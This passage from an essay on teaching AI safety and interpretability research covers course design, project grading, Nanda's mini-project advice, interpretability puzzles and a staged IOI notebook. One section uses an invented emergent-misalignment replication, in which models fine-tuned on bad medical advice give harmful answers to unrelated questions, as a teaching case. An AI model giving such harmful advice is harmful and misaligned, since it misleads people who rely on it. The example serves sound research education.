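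A conversation could show whether the students understand the change they made. Each Harvard group already had to write a one-page proposal and meet a teaching assistant about two weeks after receiving the final assignment. In a second meeting at the end, the group could explain why it chose its model and what would have changed its mind. At 30 minutes each, these meetings would take 11.5 hours for 23 groups.

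### One replication, one change

This example and its numbers are invented. Suppose a paper fine-tunes model A (trains it further) to give bad medical advice, then tests it 50 times on each of eight questions unrelated to medicine. The main figure has two bars, showing that the original model gives no harmful answers and the fine-tuned model gives them 20% of the time. Another AI model judges the answers, labelling harmful ones and discarding those too garbled to count.

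A group repeats the experiment with model A. It then changes only the model, using the same training data and settings to fine-tune model B, which comes from another developer. The group also asks both fine-tuned models medical questions that were not in the training data.

| Measurement after fine-tuning | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Readable answers to the unrelated questions | 390 of 400 | 380 of 400 |
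| Harmful answers among these | 74 (19%) | 19 (5%) |
| Bad advice on new medical questions | 92% | 35% |

The replication looks successful. Comparing the group's 19% with the published 20% gives a t′, the statistic from Cornell's pendulum lab, of about 0.4. Comparing models A and B gives a t′ of about 6, so the difference between them is unlikely to be chance alone. Both calculations treat the answers as independent, but 50 answers to the same question will often resemble each other, so the results are less precise than they look.

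Model B barely learned to give bad medical advice (last row of the table), so there may have been little bad behaviour to spread to other topics. This could explain why model B showed little emergent misalignment, even if it isn't resistant to it.

To find out, the group could train model B for longer, until it gives bad medical advice about as often as model A, and then ask it the unrelated questions again. If the share of harmful answers rises to about 19%, the original gap mostly reflected how well the training had worked. If it stays near 5%, the group has some evidence that model B is more resistant, at least to this dataset. The group should also check that the longer training has not made the answers less readable, and ideally repeat both training runs to see how much the results vary.

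A grader can check the replication in a few minutes. The change takes longer, because there is no published figure for model B and 5% could be a good result or a mistake. The grader can still assess several parts of the work:

- Did the group write down, before running the experiment, what result would count against the paper's claim?
- Did it check whether model B had learned the narrow behaviour?
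- Did it read some of the answers to see whether the judge's labels made sense?
- Does the conclusion go further than the evidence? The table shows that model B gave fewer harmful answers after the same training, but not that it is a safer model.

So Rinberg's standard of being easy to check applies to the replication more than to the change. A student could get full marks for a change that made the paper's result disappear, as long as the experiment was sound. Students need to know this before they start, or they may choose whichever change seems most likely to preserve the original result.

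### Late rubrics, short projects and busy staff

The staff did not always have the grading rubrics ready when they set the assignments. In Harvard's official course evaluation, *2025 Fall Individual Report FAS-COMPSCI 2881R-Topics in Foundations of ML* (2025), one student wrote that their group wasn't sure how closely its midterm replication had to match the paper, and asked the staff only near the deadline. A simple rule would have helped, such as asking students to match the direction and rough size of the effect and explain any gap. Rinberg thinks students coped because most worked at a graduate level and could infer what the staff wanted, but he recommends sharing rubrics earlier.

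Final projects started in early November, and the papers were due on 3 December. Students wanted more time, as did some ARENA participants, whose capstone lasts less than a week. Rinberg agrees that the projects should start earlier. This would also give students time to comment on each other's proposals, which few of them seem to have read.

The course had four teaching assistants, but most groups met with Rinberg because he was the most involved in AI safety. He had to limit the meetings strictly to 30 minutes. He also compiled a list of project ideas from other researchers, but only about five projects came from it. He is not certain the list was worth the effort, though he would probably make one again. He says he spent a lot of time on the course and that its success depends on staff who are willing to do the same.

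Forty-four of the 65 students responded to Harvard's evaluation, although fewer answered each question. The 35 who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, and 32 gave the assignments an average of 4.19. Feedback on their work averaged only 3.59, slightly below the department's 3.68, and nine of 32 students called it fair or unsatisfactory. Comments ranged from "Barely any feedback" to praise for detailed notes on projects. The 21 responses to Rinberg's own questionnaire were similar. Students enjoyed the course, then, but many got too little help finding out what was wrong with their experiments.

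### Would it work for undergraduates?

Rinberg doubts that the course would have gone as well if it had been an undergraduate class. The staff gave little weight to grades and relied on students to make an honest effort even when the instructions were vague. But about half the students were undergraduates, so their level of study may matter less than their motivation. They had chosen a graduate seminar and completed a replication over the summer to get in. A compulsory course could not count on that motivation, and its students would probably need clear rubrics from the start.

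Barak taught the course again in autumn 2026. Undergraduates, including second-year students, wrote some of the published lecture notes (Barak, 2026), so the course still isn't limited to graduate students. The second lecture now covers AI's cyber capabilities, and the economics lecture has moved from late October to 1 October. The economics notes link to experiment code, which suggests that the small weekly experiments have continued. It is less clear whether students now get their rubrics and final projects earlier.

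### What projects alone leave out

A few weeks into the 2025 course, Barak wrote that he always fears students learn less when the lectures are too philosophical and they don't get enough hands-on experience. He found it hard to set weekly homework because the topics ranged from training methods to government policy. The two projects and the optional experiments had to provide the practice instead.

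Some students shared his concern. They asked for more technical lectures, more on interpretability, and optional problem sets or hands-on exercises. One had enjoyed Homework Zero and was surprised that the class was based on reading. These requests appeared in only a few comments, and one student asked for more mini-projects without mentioning problem sets. Students also rated the assignments highly for developing research skills they might need for a dissertation (4.48 out of 5, from 29 answers), but neither survey tested students' abilities.

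The requests still point to a weakness of relying on projects. Students practise whatever their project needs. A group that identifies models from their answers may learn a lot about choosing queries without extracting an activation. In a group of four, one person may do all the fine-tuning, and with AI tools perhaps nobody has to understand the training code. Guided exercises can at least ensure that everyone tries the basic methods once.

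Students probably would have had time for a 90-minute notebook every other week. They reported spending an average of 5.5 hours a week on the course outside class, and ten of 32 found the course easy or very easy, while five found it difficult. One student reported working one or two hours in most weeks and 10 to 15 hours in total on the projects and experiments.

Such a notebook could have students fine-tune two small models on the same bad advice, one of them too briefly to learn it, and explain why the models answer unrelated questions differently. Each student would then have seen the problem with model B before choosing a change for the midterm. But if the notebooks were optional, the students who most needed the practice might skip them. The staff enforced the required reading only lightly, and Rinberg would enforce it a bit more next time. Giving completion credit for two or three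 notebooks early in the term would be an easy way to keep students from skipping them.

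## Mini-projects and puzzles that train research judgement

Harvard's students had about a month for their final projects, and many had done only a couple of replications beforehand. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks beginners should first do many projects that are much smaller. In September 2025 he laid out a sequence for people entering his field, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour.

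### From basics to sprints

The first stage, learning the basics, should take at most a month. Learners write a small transformer and practise the main techniques, such as activation patching and linear probes, until they can code them on a model like GPT-2 small. They can use ARENA alongside papers, videos and AI tutors, and Nanda doesn't expect anyone to finish it. He considers the first three sections of ARENA's introductory interpretability notebook essential and recommends the activation patching exercises. He tells learners not to worry about training sparse autoencoders.

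Learners then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects, each lasting one to five days. They don't need an original idea or a polished write-up, and Nanda warns that they will probably choose their first project badly.

After that, they work in sprints of one to two weeks, taking more care over the question and writing up good results for other people. At the end of each sprint, they normally move on unless the project is going very well.

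The proposal to replace ARENA's notebooks with sprints leaves out the weeks of smaller projects in between.

### Quick feedback first

Nanda orders research skills by how long a learner has to wait to find out whether they did well:

| Typical wait | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up |
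| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to drop a project; recognising a bad idea without trying it |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

People learn from feedback, and some skills provide far more of it than others. Someone who makes a plot every ten minutes sees 36 in a six-hour day, while someone whose research ideas each take three months to test gets only four results a year, too few to tell good judgement from luck. Nanda therefore recommends starting with the skills that give quick feedback, which also make every later project faster.

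A quick result does not always provide quick feedback, though. The truth probe's nearly perfect score on city sentences takes only minutes to obtain, but it does not reveal the probe's trouble with negation. Nanda accounts for this by listing spotting such illusions as a slow skill, though running the experiment is a fast one.

He advises beginners to set research taste aside at first. His series *My Research Process* defines taste broadly, to include designing experiments and recognising which surprises matter, so people practise some of it in any project. Beginners can mainly postpone choosing a problem, since they can borrow one from a mentor or extend a paper. For example, he suggests repeating the truth probes from *The Geometry of Truth* on a newer model, then trying to break them.

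Learners can also practise judging ideas without spending months on each one. Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, suggests listing ideas, having a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discussing the disagreements. Nanda adds that learners should predict the mentor's answer beforehand, because a wrong guess shows them which consideration they missed.

Mentors can be wrong too. Olah's post includes a comment from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who thinks most of his research mistakes came from listening to mentors' criticism. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns about survivorship bias, since we rarely hear from people who ignored good advice and failed. Nanda observes that novices usually become confident in their ideas before their ideas become good, which is a reason for most beginners to listen to their mentors.

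### Habits for a short project

If a learner has learned nothing new after two hours, Nanda recommends trying another approach. If two or three approaches fail, they can drop the problem. The test is whether they are learning, so two hours spent ruling out a bug would count as progress. Nanda also warns learners against changing projects so often that they never learn how to get unstuck.

Once learners have a favoured explanation, they should try to prove it wrong. Nanda suggests setting a five-minute timer, listing ways the explanation could be false, and turning the list into experiments.

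After each project, learners spend at least an hour reviewing what they tried, what worked, which mistakes they made and what they would change. This is easier if they wrote down their predictions beforehand, because someone who expected a probe to keep working on negated statements may later remember having had doubts.

### The evidence for this advice

By 2025, Nanda had mentored about 50 junior researchers in three years. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, applicants to his part of the MATS fellowship spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a problem of their choice. About 32 of them then do three part-time weeks of preparation, which includes mini-projects, and a two-week sprint in pairs. The best eight or so continue to a 12-week research programme.

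The median participant rated the five-week phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. This rating is a guess, like ARENA's estimates of self-study time. Nanda's recent fellows have all published at leading conferences, but he selected them largely for how well they did in the sprint, so their success doesn't show that the sprint improved their judgement.

The order of the stages therefore rests on expert opinion, as do Olah's exercises. He thinks they helped him and a few people he advised, but tells readers to treat them skeptically. Northeastern University invited students in its interpretability course to join a study of learning outcomes, which could eventually provide better evidence about project-based teaching.

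### Puzzles

A puzzle gives learners a fixed question and a working model but no steps to follow. In 2023, McDougall began publishing monthly challenges to accompany ARENA. He trained small transformers on tasks such as recognising palindromes or sorting a list, and participants had a month to explain how each one worked. He wanted them to practise using standard tools rather than discover anything new.

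The series stopped after McDougall became busy with his job, and Bau Lab started a similar one in April 2026. Its second puzzle is a network that counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten.

In a recorded March 2026 meeting, a Bau Lab member said that puzzles would let students who ask to do research with the lab show what their work is like (Bau Lab, 2026). The puzzle networks are also small enough for people to understand almost completely, which is rarely possible with real models. The lab had not decided whether to solve each puzzle before releasing it. In a course, the instructor should solve each one first, or they won't know whether a student who is stuck after three days needs a hint or the puzzle is unreasonable.

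#### Finding the largest two-digit number

Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026) includes a harder version of the single-digit network from the beginning. The numbers run from 0 to 99, and the network reads each as two tokens, the tens digit and the ones digit. It has two attention layers and is 100% accurate. The starter notebook loads the network, runs it and plots its attention. The approach below is one a solver might take, not the lab's solution.

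The network reads the list 39, 72, 48 as 3, 9, 7, 2, 4, 8. It can't just look for the largest digit, because the 9 belongs to 39. It also can't choose the largest tens digit and the largest ones digit separately, because that would give 79. Suppose the solver plots the first layer's attention and sees each ones digit attending to the tens digit before it. The first layer may be joining digits into numbers, but that leaves at least two possibilities:

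- The second layer compares whole numbers and picks the largest.
- The first layer also finds the largest tens digit, 7, and the second layer picks the largest ones digit that follows a 7.

Both algorithms give the right answer for every list, so the solver can't distinguish them from the network's answers, but activation patching can help. The solver runs the network on 39, 12, 48, saves the activation at the "2" after the first layer, and inserts it at the same place while the network reads 39, 72, 48. Both lists have a 2 there, so the patch changes only what the network has stored about the digit before it.

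If the network compares whole numbers, it should now treat 72 as 12 and answer 48. If it found the largest tens digit separately, it already has the 7, so its answer should still be in the seventies. An answer of 48 would be good evidence for the first explanation, but an answer in the seventies would be weaker evidence for the second, because the network might have read the 7 through a route the patch didn't affect.

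The solver can test the first explanation further by measuring attention scores. Suppose the score rises by a for each step in the tens digit and by b for each step in the ones digit. For 30 to score higher than 29, 3a must be greater than 2a + 9b, so a must be more than nine times b. If the solver finds that a is only five times b, this version of the explanation must be wrong, because the network never confuses 29 and 30.

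#### How strict the check should be

A good check of whether someone understands a network has to involve the network's internals. If a network finds the largest number in a list, a one-line program can match its output on every list without explaining how it works. *Capture the Flag Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* gives solvers a palindrome classifier with a piece missing, and they have to set the weights of one attention head by hand. If the repaired network works, they have probably understood what that head needed to do.

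Hilton (2026) proposes a stricter standard in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*. The researcher estimates the network's loss by reasoning about its weights instead of running it on sample inputs, and the estimate must be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computing. Hilton finds this surprisingly difficult even for some networks with only dozens or hundreds of parameters, so predicting the results of a few patches is a more realistic standard for a course.

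Bau Lab asks for a clean notebook that presents the solution, separate from the solver's rough work. This is good practice in explaining, but the clean notebook leaves out the dead ends. An instructor could also ask students to describe one explanation they believed for a while and the experiment that ruled it out.

There seems to be no study of whether people who solve puzzles become better at research. Nanda no longer recommends interpreting toy models as a research topic, because toy models are too different from real ones, but he doesn't think throwaway projects need to be novel.

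### Opening up a guided notebook in three steps

The plan below is an invented example that nobody has tested with students. It begins where ARENA's exercise on indirect object identification (IOI) ends, when students have GPT-2 small and a working function for the logit difference. The three steps take about a week in total. At each step, students make one more decision themselves, much as fading has them complete one more part of a solution. They submit a written prediction before every experiment and lose no marks if it is wrong.

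The closest evidence in favour comes from the Canadian physics course, but its students practised for months, so a single week may achieve much less.

#### Step 1: new prompts

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) summarises the algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 small: find the two names, detect which one is repeated, and predict the other. Students have to write prompts that this algorithm can't complete. One might be "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary was tired, so John gave a drink to". The answer is still Mary, but both names appear twice.

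**Prediction:** "The average logit difference will fall to about 0, because no name is left unrepeated."

A fall would not confirm this, since the model may do worse on any longer sentence. Students need a comparison prompt with "it was late" in place of "Mary was tired". They also need both orders of the names with each person as the giver, which makes four versions of every sentence.

Students are likely to go wrong by testing only one name order, which is the most tempting shortcut. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes subtle differences between how GPT-2 small handles "When Mary and John" and "When John and Mary", although it answers both correctly. The signal that stops the model from repeating the giver's name also mostly encodes whether that name came first or second. A student who always puts the giver first could think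 the model is tracking John when it is tracking the first position.

Students may also show only the examples that worked. *My Research Process* recommends choosing examples at random. If the results look odd, the instructor can compare them with *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which tests the IOI circuit on prompts that repeat the indirect object.

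#### Step 2: a measure

Students now choose how to measure whether the second "Mary" makes the model worse at the task. The two prompts from the earlier logit exercise show how much the choice matters:

| Measure | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Right name beats wrong name | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Right name is the top choice | Yes | No | 50% |
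| Probability of the right name | 84% | 11% | 48% |

Published error rates also vary widely. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) counts 640 errors in 60,000 IOI prompts, or about 1%, when the scoring compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an error rate of one in five, and differences between the prompts may explain part of the gap.

The prediction is, "The right name will be the top choice less often, because the model will sometimes output 'her' instead, but the right name will still beat the wrong one about as often as before."

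One likely mistake is to calculate all four measures and report whichever shows the largest effect. Another is to assume that a higher number is always better, even when testing a circuit as an explanation of the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), the proposed IOI circuit gets a logit difference of 3.62, higher than the full model's. A circuit that scores above the model is as inaccurate as one that scores equally far below it. A circuit can score too high if it leaves out "negative name mover" heads, which lower the score of the correct name, as *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) explains.

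A circuit's overall rate of agreement with the model can also mislead students. On the 60,000 prompts, a circuit that always gave the right answer would agree with the model 98.9% of the time but explain none of the model's 640 errors. Students should therefore report agreement separately for the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

#### Step 3: a question

Each student brings three questions about IOI and guesses how a mentor will rate each one from 1 to 10. After comparing the guesses with the mentor's ratings, the student chooses one question to investigate for two or three days.

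Students who have no project ideas can take one from Nanda's *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, which lists suggestions from Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the original paper on indirect object identification (IOI), with notes on difficulty. One suggestion is to find out what duplicate token heads, which detect repeated tokens, do outside IOI. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) addresses a similar question about whole circuits by comparing IOI with a task about coloured objects.

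"I predict that when a sentence repeats 'lamp' instead of a name, these heads will attend to the first 'lamp' at least half as strongly as they do with names. If the ratio is less than a tenth, I will conclude that they mainly detect names."

One likely failure is choosing a question that is too big. Variengien describes the role of the MLPs, the layers between the attention layers, as a broad and hard question, so it is a poor choice for a three-day project. Another likely failure is that a student sees the expected attention pattern and concludes that those heads matter without changing the heads' output to check.

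A student who wants a smaller system could train one. Adhikari's *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* reports that a one-layer network with two attention heads can solve a symbolic version of IOI perfectly. The known circuit in GPT-2 small is far bigger, so the student can't assume the larger model works the same way.

#### Grading

Nanda looks for applicants who state a hypothesis, gather evidence for and against it, and explain both clearly. The criteria below adapt this to the three steps, with ten points for each:

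| | Prediction (2 points) | Experiment (4 points) | Conclusion (4 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts | Follows from the proposed algorithm | Has a comparison prompt and all four versions | Separates the effect of repetition from length and name order |
| Measure | Says where two measures should disagree | Uses the measure chosen in advance and reports any others | Claims only what the measure can show |
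| Question | Names a result that would count against the student's view | Fits the time limit and includes an intervention | Considers another explanation and shows random examples |

The grader should also ask the student, in a short oral check, what they would have concluded from the opposite result. A student whose question has no clear answer after three days can still get full marks for explaining why. Nanda likewise prefers a well-analysed negative result to a poorly supported positive one.
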